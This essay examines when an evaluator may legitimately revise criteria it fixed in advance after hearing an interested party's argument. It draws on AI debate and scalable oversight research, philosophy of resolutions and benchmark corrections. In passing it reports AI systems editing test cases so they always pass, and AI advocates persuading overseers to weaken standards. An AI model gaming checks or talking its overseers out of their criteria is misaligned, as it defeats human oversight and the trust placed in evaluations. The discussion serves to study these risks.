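# Legitimate revision of pre-committed evaluation criteria after exposure to arguments

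## Criteria fixed in advance, and what an argument can change

Pre-committed evaluation criteria are standards that a judge writes down and fixes before seeing the case or hearing anyone argue about it. A hiring committee agrees on what it is looking for before it opens the applications. A medical researcher who preregisters a trial names the outcome that will count as success before the first patient enrols. Before anyone tests a new AI model, the company building it decides which tests it must pass. The judge may be one person, a panel, or another AI model.

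Sometimes, partway through an evaluation, someone argues that one of the criteria is bad. They may well be right, because people write criteria with incomplete knowledge, and the first real case can expose a fault that nobody had noticed. But the person making the argument often stands to gain from the change, and a judge who drops a standard whenever someone argues well against it doesn't really have one. When may the judge change the criteria after hearing such an argument, and how could anyone tell afterwards whether it had improved the standard or only weakened it?

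A *criterion* is a stated standard by which a judge decides a case, such as "the candidate must have published in the field". The *verdict* is the decision on that case, such as "this candidate passes". *Exposure* is the moment a judge learns the argument, data or outcome that could sway the choice of criteria. The *advocate* is the person or AI system whose argument prompts the proposed change. A *revision* is a change that the judge makes after exposure to a pre-committed criterion, its weight or its threshold. A committee makes a revision if it rewrites its list of criteria a week after the applications arrive, with a favourite candidate in mind, but not if it rewrites the list the day before they arrive. Cutting a criterion's weight from 30% to 10% after exposure is also a revision, even if the wording stays the same.

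### Why judges fix criteria beforehand

The most obvious reason to fix criteria in advance is consistency. The University of Oregon's *Turning Qualifications Into Selection Criteria*, a guide for hiring committees, tells members to agree on how much weight each criterion gets. Otherwise one member may apply different weights to different applicants, or two members may screen the same applicant differently, and either inconsistency leaves more room for unconscious bias. People who evaluate AI systems have a similar reason. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that searches for a good rubric (a written list of criteria for an AI judge to follow) and fixes the wording of the best one before applying it to new cases. The same record of an AI agent's actions then always receives the same verdict, but any mistake in the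 rubric is repeated too.

Judges also tend to find fault with methods whose results they did not expect, and committing to a standard first seems to prevent this. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the best evidence from psychological experiments, a large study that Charles Ebersole ran in 2019. Participants read about research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Some of the research assigned children to one or the other at random, and some used statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other respects. One group of participants had to say which method they considered more valid before learning the results. Participants who had not committed in this way rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted what they already believed. This effect disappeared among those who had committed. The study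 tests fixing criteria in advance fairly directly, but nobody argued with the participants, and a skilled advocate might have swayed them anyway.

In the same data, the parents' beliefs predicted their judgments, but their hopes did not. This was surprising because an earlier, smaller study had suggested that people bend their standards towards what they hope is true. In that study, parents who believed in home care but planned to use day care favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. If the newer result is right, choosing judges who have no stake in the result would not be enough, because they would still have expectations.

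Hiring experiments no longer give good support to the claim that evaluators generally rewrite their criteria to suit a favourite. In experiments that Uhlmann and Cohen published in 2005 and 2007, people evaluating applicants for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief, shifted the hiring criteria in favour of the male applicant. But when Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the work with a larger sample, the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who thought themselves especially objective did construct criteria that favoured one gender, but they favoured women rather than men.

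### When the judge knows less than the advocate

A hiring committee can usually check what a candidate tells it, but an overseer of AI systems may not be able to check what a system tells them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Much of the theory treats the gap between system and supervisor as one of computing power, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that it probably has more to do with facts about the world that the system has learned and humans have not.

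That kind of gap is a particular problem for criteria, because someone who argues that a test measures the wrong thing normally appeals to a fact about the test or the thing tested, which the overseer may be unable to check. The overseer may also be unable to reproduce the reasoning it assesses, and according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an advocate can frame even truthful evidence in a way that influences the overseer's later judgments. The difficulty probably grows with the gap. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a contest in four games and estimated success rates between 9.4% and 51.7% when the overseen system was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The estimated rates were lower for even stronger systems.

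*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate* as a way to help the weaker judge. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge follows a standing instruction, such as to choose the system that gave the most true and useful information. This instruction is a pre-committed criterion, and the rules include no step at which a debater may propose a different one.

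*Consultancy* is debate without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised it as a baseline for measuring debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert who has read a story argues for one answer to a question about it, and the judge sees only the excerpts that the expert reveals. Half the time the expert has to defend the wrong answer. The design imitates the worst case of a common way of training language models, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain. They warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit their judges'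 biases.

Consultancy is the closer of the two to everyday life. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in that position. Formal oversight protocols, by contrast, remain largely experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

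The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute has sketched a plan for such a use. An AI system works on a research question inside a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and then sends the developers something like a research paper. The developers use the paper only if it survives a series of debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. The scheme assumes that the human judgments underneath it reliably reward correct answers. An advocate that could persuade those humans to change their idea of a good answer would undermine that assumption, even without winning any debates on the facts.

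### Four things an argument can change

An argument can change a *belief about the case*. Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first system then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. This puts Alaska ahead until the second system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes the judge's beliefs and the likely winner, but not what makes a holiday good.

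An argument can change *how a judge applies a criterion*. The University of Oregon guide gives the example of a required "PhD in X or related field" and has the committee ask which fields count as related. If an applicant to an economics department persuades the committee that statistics counts as a related field, the committee has decided what falls under the requirement without changing its wording.

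An argument can also change *the criterion itself*, and only this kind of change is a revision. The same applicant might persuade the committee that a doctorate is a poor sign of research ability, and the committee might drop the requirement.

Finally, an argument can change *the verdict* without changing anything else. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that, with the evidence unchanged, differences in presentation moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

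In practice, the line between applying a criterion and changing it is hard to enforce. A committee that stretches "related field" to cover every department in the university has in effect abolished the requirement without changing its wording. The line depends on how much the committee wrote down beforehand. Adding statistics after reading the applications is a revision if the committee had listed the related fields, but only an interpretation if it had left the phrase open. Vague criteria therefore give an advocate plenty of room to persuade, because the judge can reach the verdict the advocate wants without making a revision that anyone could object to.

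Comparing verdicts does not settle whether a criterion has been revised either. A verdict may change because a belief changed, as in the holiday debate, while the criteria stay the same. A panel may also loosen a criterion for a proposal that fails on other grounds. The verdict is then unchanged, but the criterion has been revised, and the next proposal benefits from the change.

AI systems sometimes change a criterion without offering any argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, they often edit the test cases so that these always pass, which is easier than solving the problem. This is clearly not a legitimate revision. Legitimacy is harder to determine when the system instead gives the judge a reason to change the test.

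### A panel and its fourth criterion

Suppose that a company has an AI system write research plans, and that a panel of human researchers decides which plans get computing time. Every plan comes with results from a small pilot experiment. Before it sees any plan, the panel fixes five criteria, and a plan must meet all of them:

1. The plan states a hypothesis that its own experiments could refute.
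2. The effect in the pilot is large enough to matter in practice, by a threshold that the panel sets in advance.
3. Another team can rerun the pilot from the code and data supplied.
4. The effect replicates on a second family of models, meaning models that a different developer built and trained.
5. The work fits within a fixed budget of computing time.

Next to the fourth criterion the panel notes its purpose, which is to screen out accidental results.

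The panel receives a plan for a training method that makes models admit more often that they do not know an answer. In the pilot, the method works well on one family of models but has no effect on the second. The plan misses the fourth criterion and meets the other four, so it fails under the panel's own rules.

The AI system now becomes an advocate. It accepts that the replication failed and does not claim that the panel misread its own wording, but it argues that the fourth criterion measures the wrong thing. Developers train their models so differently, it says, that the failure on the second family shows only that the method depends on some feature that family lacks. To find out whether the result is accidental, the panel should have asked whether the effect persists when someone retrains the *first* family from fresh starting points. The pilot happens to include several such runs, and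 the effect appears in all of them.

This is a respectable argument, but it is also the one that would get the plan accepted. The panel cannot settle the matter from its note on the criterion's purpose, because an "accidental result" could be due to chance, which repeated runs would catch, or to a quirk of one model family, which they would miss. Nobody on the panel knows enough about the two families to check the system's account of why the replication failed. It is also too late for the members to consider a change without knowing which plan it would rescue.

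The panel has four options:

- It can keep the criterion. The plan fails, and later plans face the same five criteria.
- It can change the criterion for this case. The panel asks for repeated runs where it used to ask for a second family, assesses the plan again and accepts it.
- It can change the criterion for later cases only. This plan still fails under the old wording, and plans that arrive afterwards face the new one.
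- It can void the evaluation and run it again. No verdict stands, and the same panel or a different one settles the criteria afresh before assessing the plan from the beginning.

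## Whether fixed criteria may be changed at all

Someone who thinks that fixed criteria should never change after exposure would tell the panel to keep its fourth criterion, whatever the AI system argued. The argument against that view has three premises:

1. People who write criteria before they see any cases make mistakes in them.
2. Cases, and arguments about cases, reveal some of these mistakes.
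3. A judge who knowingly applies a mistaken criterion reaches verdicts that defeat the criterion's purpose.

If all three premises are true, a judge should at least sometimes change a criterion after exposure to arguments. The premises don't settle how often, or whether the change should help the case that prompted it. Anyone who wants to rule out revision altogether has to reject at least one premise, and there are objections to each.

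### Mistakes in criteria written blind

*RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for rubrics that AI models write, relies on careful people being able to write good criteria from the task alone. Its human annotators turn each instruction into two to ten yes-or-no checks without seeing any response, so that no response can bias them. They also write down requirements that the instruction only implies. For example, a request for a walking tour for the elderly implies rest breaks and accessible routes. If annotators can foresee that much, perhaps mistakes in criteria are just bad drafting, and the remedy is to draft better rather than revise later.

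Better drafting helps, but nobody has managed to prevent every mistake this way, and some published benchmarks contain wrong answer keys. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes people using a tool that scores texts with a language model. One participant had a criterion for blood loss, noticed only while reading the cases that blood loss is more dangerous for children than for adults, and then added a criterion for age. Anyone could have thought of that beforehand, but someone who has to think of everything beforehand will miss something.

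### Discovering criteria by grading

The premise that cases reveal mistakes has more evidence behind it, though that evidence is also more awkward. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term *criteria drift* for the way people's criteria change as they grade. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer marks individual outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

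Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In the standard task, a model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The participants had to produce a set of checks for this output. Seven began with criteria and two by grading.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were as they graded. Five wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. One participant who regretted starting with criteria said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote only "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable because the original criterion did not cover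 it.

Two participants required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the names be proper nouns. The old rule may have been too strict for the task, or the participants may have got used to the model's failings and lowered the standard to fit. We can't tell which from the study, because there was no independently correct rule to compare theirs with.

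Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before judging outputs. Nine people and 40 minutes are weak support for such a strong claim, and they acknowledge that the sample was small and that participants had little time to repeat the process. They doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because the criteria had changed to suit the particular outputs. The study shows only that people revise their criteria even when nobody argues for a change or stands to gain from one.

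*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) more systematically compared criteria from before and after exposure to AI-written answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used dietary advice or tutoring. Each read a request to an AI system, such as one for breakfast advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-written answers and refined their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same.

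The criteria drifted again once the dietitians saw answers. Beforehand, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, and afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Some additions clearly filled gaps. When an answer to a question about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian thought unsuitable, she added a criterion that excluded them by name. Other additions only described features of the answers. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should give its view of the product right away. The criteria of experts, lay people and models also became more similar, often converging on features that the answers happened to have.

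The best objection to the premise is that when seeing cases changes people's criteria, it may do so by making them want more of whatever they have just seen. Szymanski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and compare the effect to *overfitting*, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

Standards can also change without any new discovery. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They looked only at pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose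 from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. It rose among repeat voters too, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. The most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations. Expert ratings shift too, so *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for changes in its raters' standards before comparing two rounds of AI-written ideas.

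These votes raise a problem for both sides. They show that a judge's standard can shift for reasons unrelated to its quality, which is a reason to distrust a revision that merely feels right. But the voters' standard shifted even though they had no written criteria to revise and the options on the screen never changed. A panel that leaves its criteria unchanged could likewise end up applying a different standard than it did at the start, especially if the criteria contain words like "acceptable".

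The premise still holds, because only *some* of the changes have to be corrections. The dietitian's exclusion of unsuitable diets looks like one, and so does the criterion for age, since blood loss is more dangerous for a child regardless of which patient is being scored. Rules against gaming a rubric are another example, because an author is unlikely to forbid a trick before seeing a model use it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) drew new criteria from a model's responses while the model was still in training. The additions included a rule against over-specification and over-enumeration, which are ways of padding an answer so that something in it earns credit.

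### Applying a criterion known to be wrong

Twice during the EvalGen study, a participant marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. The marks were meant to show the tool what the participant wanted, so these two gave it false information, which is the kind of failure the third premise describes.

A defender of fixed criteria can answer that a criterion usually has more than one purpose. It helps a panel pick out good plans, but it also helps the panel judge this month's plans the same way as last month's and lets people know what they have to meet. A verdict that fails the first purpose may still serve the others. This is true, and it matters for deciding when a new criterion should take effect and what happens to plans that failed under the old one, but it is a poor reason to keep the old criterion indefinitely. If repeated runs caught accidental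 results better than a second family of models, a panel that refused to switch would treat every plan alike but keep rejecting good ones.

The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem, because the premise applies only to a judge who knows that a criterion is mistaken. The panel doesn't know this about its fourth criterion. It has only heard a good argument from an interested party. Most judges in this position merely believe that the criterion is mistaken, and a skilled advocate can produce that belief. So all three premises can be true without permitting this panel to revise.

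### Resolutions made to withstand an argument

One can defend strict adherence even if the criteria contain mistakes, because the judge expected people to argue against the criteria and committed to them in advance partly for that reason.

Richard Holton develops the same idea for a single person in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* He treats a *resolution* as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person fears having later. Suppose a woman decides in the afternoon to work that evening, because she expects to want to do something else by then. If she gives up the plan because of the desire she foresaw, Holton would normally call her weak-willed. If she eats at a different restaurant from the one she had intended because of a new desire, she is merely fickle, because she never meant that plan to withstand contrary desires.

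Holton separates *reconsidering* a resolution, which means reopening the question, from *revising* it. A resolution gives its maker a reason not to reconsider when she is prompted by the desire she made it to defeat, and only very unusual circumstances outweigh this reason. Once she reconsiders, her having made the resolution becomes one consideration among many. According to Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), it is irrational for her to reconsider, decide that revising would be rational, and then not revise, but it is not irrational to leave the question closed, even if reopening it would have led her to revise.

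When the panel fixed its criteria, it could foresee that whoever proposed a rejected plan would find fault with the criterion it failed. Receiving such an argument is therefore no reason to reconsider the criterion, however convincing the argument is. On this view, the panel's mistake was to consider the AI system's argument at all. Once it had weighed the argument and agreed with it, the panel could not keep the criterion without being irrational in Holton's sense. Holton thinks that refusing to reconsider has to be a habit, because a person who deliberates about whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. The equivalent for a panel would be a rule about which arguments it will consider. The debate proposal of Irving and colleagues in effect includes such a rule, since debaters cannot challenge the judge's instruction.

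Temptation is like exposure to an argument in one respect: it often changes what people think best as well as what they want. Bales and Handfield (2021) call this a fundamental threat to the authority of resolutions, though they believe it has a simple solution. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) examines how moral resolutions help people withstand the rationalisations that temptation produces. His example is Barack Obama's announcement "We don't torture", which he reads as a statement of resolve. Such a resolution is useful when someone has a clever argument for an exception.

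Holton doesn't think people should keep every resolution, though. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and the thirst is far worse than they expected, it would be stubborn to continue. He also allows that dropping a resolution isn't weakness of will if the person has become convinced that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction is a rationalisation that the desire set off.

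The exception for false premises closely fits the panel's situation. The AI system argues that the fourth criterion rests on the false premise that failure on a second family of models is a sign of an accidental result. The panel may learn something new about its test from this argument, whereas a smoker learns nothing new about smoking from a craving. But the panel can't apply the exception just because it thinks it has discovered a false premise. People who are rationalising think the same, and an advocate who wanted to create that impression would argue just as this one does.

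### Deciding in advance to ignore evidence

A very strict panel might refuse to allow exceptions, saying it already knows that its criteria are right. The *dogmatism paradox* is about whether knowledge can justify such a refusal. According to Borges, the paradox goes back to a lecture Saul Kripke gave in Cambridge in 1972. Gilbert Harman discussed a version in a book the following year, and Kripke published his own only in 2011.

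Suppose you know that your car is in the car park. Then it is there, so any evidence that it isn't is misleading, because it supports something false. You shouldn't let misleading evidence change your mind. So you may ignore a colleague who tells you that the car has gone, the attendant who tells you the same thing, and everyone after them. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd, because it lets you refuse to check no matter how many people tell you the car has gone.

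Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before anyone spoke to you, you knew where the car was, and you could infer that any report that it was elsewhere would be misleading. After several people have told you that it has gone, you may no longer know that it is there, even if it is. In that case, you can't use your former knowledge to dismiss what they told you.

In Kripke's version, someone who knows a thing now resolves not to be moved by any later evidence against it. This closely resembles fixing criteria in advance, and it shows where strict adherence goes too far. If the panel ignored every argument against its fourth criterion because the criterion is right and the arguments must therefore be misleading, it would be claiming knowledge it never had. It chose the criterion because it seemed sensible, before seeing any of the plans. Even if the panel had known the criterion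 was right, a good enough argument could have made it lose that knowledge. The policy would also protect bad criteria as much as good ones, because the panel would dismiss arguments against either.

A better reason for refusing to act on the argument is that the panel is a poor judge of it, which can be true even if the argument is right. But this reason holds only while the panel has no reliable way to check the argument. If a competent person with no stake in the plan could find out why the method failed on the second family, the panel's own ignorance would no longer be a good reason not to ask.

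### Revision only by a set procedure

That suggests a position between never revising and revising whenever an argument convinces the judge. The judge may revise its criteria, but only by a procedure it fixed along with them. It then decides how to handle objections before anyone has raised one, when it has no favourite to protect. This keeps much of what is attractive in Holton's account without treating every objection as a temptation.

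Such procedures can be very strict. *MetaRubric* (2026), which concerns training models with rubrics, lets a model propose at most one change to the description of a criterion and keeps the original rubric as a fixed reference. The model may use a response to find unclear wording but not "to redefine the target", and it may not add a requirement, weaken one that the response failed to meet, or change the weights. These rules would block the AI system's proposal to the panel, since replacing a second family with repeated runs removes a requirement that the plan failed to meet. The system could not persuade the panel to make the change, but if it is right about the criterion, the criterion would stay wrong.

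Szymanski and colleagues recommend a looser workflow, in which experts first write criteria from the task alone and later study the outputs slowly, noting errors and missing content instead of giving quick scores. The researchers hope that working slowly will keep the experts tied to their professional standards. Nobody has yet tested this workflow in practice.

A procedure for revising criteria is worth having only if it works better than both revising whenever the panel is convinced and never revising. Suppose the panel receives ten proposals to change its criteria over a year, and three of them identify real faults. If it revises whenever it is convinced, it accepts all three good changes and five of the seven bad ones. If it never revises, it accepts none. If it follows a procedure, it accepts two good changes and one bad one.

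| Policy | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Net result if a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good | Net result if it does twice as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revise when convinced | 3 | 5 | −2 | −7 |
| Revise by procedure | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The procedure easily beats revising when convinced. Never revising is the tougher rival: if bad changes are twice as harmful, the procedure only draws level with it, and that is before anyone counts the time it takes. In general, a procedure beats never revising only if

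*g* × *G* > *b* × *H* + *C*,

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad changes it lets through, *G* is the benefit of a good change, *H* is the harm of a bad one, and *C* is the cost of running the procedure. The numbers won't stay still either. Once advocates learn that the panel sometimes changes its criteria, they have a reason to bring more objections and to choose them for persuasiveness, so the share of good proposals may well fall.

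Estimating *g* and *b* requires cases where someone knows independently whether the criterion was at fault. Agreement among the judges can't substitute for that knowledge. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method in which a language model edits a rubric to make it clearer, without using any human verdicts. AI judges then agreed more with one another but no more with humans. A unanimous panel vote for a new fourth criterion would likewise be weak evidence for the change, because all the members had heard the same argument.

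## How error correction differs from persuasion-induced drift

If the panel votes to replace its fourth criterion, it may have fixed a fault or been persuaded to make a bad change. In *error correction*, a judge revises a criterion because it served its stated purpose badly, for reasons that hold no matter who gains from the change. In *persuasion-induced drift*, the criteria change because the advocate is convincing, not because the criteria were faulty.

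Both definitions concern the cause of a change, so reading the new criterion won't show which one happened. Two variations on the case can help. In the first, the fourth criterion has no fault, but the AI system argues against it just as well. If the panel would still replace the criterion, the panel is open to drift. In the second, the fault is real, but the panel learns of it from a dull memo by someone with nothing to gain. If the panel would still replace the criterion, the fault alone is enough to persuade the panel. A panel that would make the change in both variations may end up with a better criterion this time, but an equally good argument would have led it to drop a sound one.

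A real fault in a criterion doesn't show that the proposed replacement is better. For example, testing a second family of models may be a poor way to catch accidental results, but replacing that test with repeated runs may be worse.

Asking the members whether they changed their minds for good reasons won't show whether they did. A member who has grasped a real fault and one whom a skilled advocate has misled have much the same experience. Someone explained a problem they hadn't seen, and then they saw it. Both can truthfully say that it felt like learning something. The advocate's honesty doesn't help much either, because an AI system can be honestly mistaken about why its method failed on the second family, and a system arguing only to get the computing time can be right.

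### What a convincing argument is worth

How much should it count, then, that an argument has convinced the panel? That depends on how often convincing arguments turn up against criteria that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose that 10% of criteria are faulty, and that an advocate can produce a convincing case against 90% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 criteria, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The advocate has a convincing case against 90 of the faulty ones and 540 of the sound ones. So the chance that a criterion is faulty, given a convincing case against it, is

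0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The panel started with a 10% probability that the criterion was faulty, and being convinced should raise it only to 14%. A more eloquent advocate wouldn't change that figure much. If the advocate could make a convincing case against every faulty criterion, the probability would rise to about 16%. If it could also do so against every sound criterion, the probability would fall back to 10%, because being convinced would no longer be evidence of a fault.

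The 60% is where the trouble lies. Suppose the panel adds a check that still lets through convincing cases against 90% of the faulty criteria, but against only 5% of the sound ones. The chance of a fault, once a case has passed the check, is then

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%.

Even with such a good check, a third of the panel's changes would replace a sound criterion. Real checks will also reject some correct arguments. If this one passed cases against only 60% of the faulty criteria, a criterion would have a 57% chance of being faulty when the case against it passed, and 40 of the 100 faulty criteria would stay in use.

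These rates are made up. Experiments on how often judges change their verdicts give some idea of the real rates, but the starting figure of 10% is harder to estimate because few people know how many of their own criteria are faulty.

### Five tests

The panel could put five questions to any proposed change:

1. *Reversal:* would the panel accept the change if it hurt the advocate?
2. *Independence:* can someone show the fault without relying on the advocate's argument?
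3. *Purpose:* does the change serve the purpose that the panel wrote down beforehand?
4. *Past cases:* does the new criterion give sensible verdicts on cases that the panel has already decided?
5. *New information:* does the argument rest on something the panel didn't know, or does it only reweigh what the panel knew already?

People who repair AI benchmarks already use versions of the independence and purpose tests. The other three tests are based on reasoning from the definitions, and no experiments support them.

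For the reversal test, the panel imagines a plan with the opposite results, in which the method works on both families of models but the effect vanishes in half of the repeated runs on the first. This plan would fail under the rule that the AI system proposes. Some members would probably object to rejecting it, because success on a second family should count in the plan's favor. If so, they don't believe that repeated runs should *replace* the second family. At most, they believe that the panel should require both, and the system's original plan still fails under that rule.

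This test detects favouritism but not error. If the advocate has thoroughly convinced the panel of something false, the panel will apply the false rule just as firmly when it counts against the advocate. Members may also be bad at predicting what they would have done, so a real plan with the opposite results would be better than an imaginary one.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used independent repairs to correct Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. In a benchmark, the answer key is the criterion, because an answer passes if it matches the key. Two teams of experts worked separately on each question that seemed faulty but repairable, and other experts then chose between the two repairs or combined them. The project kept 641 questions unchanged, revised 1,170 and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. The panel could also label a criterion uncertain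 when it can't tell whether the criterion is at fault.

Sometimes a fault shows up without anyone arguing at all. The method of Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, uses only the record of which models got which questions right. It assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

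σ(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *zⱼ* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Better models should then do better on every question. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with it, and an expert takes a look. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. The method misses some faults, though, and a perfectly good question can look suspicious if it calls for an unusual skill.

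The independence test has difficulty with faults that nobody would have found unprompted. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems, with solutions by the experts who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several of them wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. If the test had required somebody to notice the errors unprompted, the wrong answers might well have stayed in the key.

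A sensible version of the test therefore lets the advocate say where to look but requires someone else to show what is wrong there. A physicist can do this by reworking the problem from the beginning. This is harder for the panel, because someone would need to run experiments to find out why the method failed on the second family.

The purpose test also has a precedent in *HLE-Verified*. Repairers had to preserve what a question was meant to test and make as few edits as possible, and a question they couldn't fix within those limits counted as beyond repair. People can still disagree about what a question was meant to test. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because chips carry out the two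 calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because they took the question to be about the algorithm and not the hardware.

That seems right, but an engineer could defend the old answer as a better description of what a real computer does. The purpose test settles this only if someone wrote down beforehand which of the two the question was about. The panel's note about "accidental results" is too vague in the same way.

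The panel could test the new criterion, which requires repeated runs, by checking which of the plans it approved last year would have been rejected. If the new criterion would have rejected most of the plans that later succeeded, it is probably a bad one. But the panel gave no computing time to the plans that failed the old criterion, so it doesn't know how they would have turned out, and those are the plans the new criterion would let in. The panel can therefore use its records to show that the new criterion is too strict far more easily than to show that it is too loose.

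Asking for "sensible" verdicts is also somewhat circular, because the members learned what looks sensible while using the old criterion. A real correction should lead to different verdicts in some past cases. Whether the panel should change the original verdicts is a separate matter.

The last test is whether the panel has learned anything new. When it wrote the fourth criterion, it already knew that developers train their models differently. If the AI system only makes this fact more vivid, the panel is reweighing something it had already considered, now knowing which plan the new weighing would rescue. If the system instead pointed to a technical document showing that the second family lacks a component the method needs, the panel would learn a new fact that someone could look up.

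However, some corrections involve no new facts. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had all the information they needed when they made their mistakes, but they were missing a step in a calculation that anyone with the training could check. So the test should count a checkable inference as equivalent to a new fact, and treat only changes of emphasis as suspect.

### The second version of FrontierMath

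FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, went through a much larger correction. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before its release. When others reviewed a random subsample again, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, according to Epoch. But on 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had checked the flags thoroughly.

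Version 2 came out on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. This is more than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, so the later work did more than weed out false alarms.

This procedure does fairly well on the independence test. People used the AI's flags to decide where to look, and Epoch published corrected scores only after the human review. The review also covered the benchmark itself rather than one model's objections to its own scores.

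The reversal test matters here because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part, and the solutions to 237 of them. Yet the corrections don't seem to have favoured OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for all models on version 2 and similar rankings. The top model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

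Stable rankings are reassuring, but rankings alone can't prove whether a change was a correction or drift. *HLE-Verified* raised the scores of seven models by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points and left their order unchanged. Truong and colleagues recount that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place when researchers corrected GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The old ranking was wrong because the benchmark's faults had hurt some models more than others.

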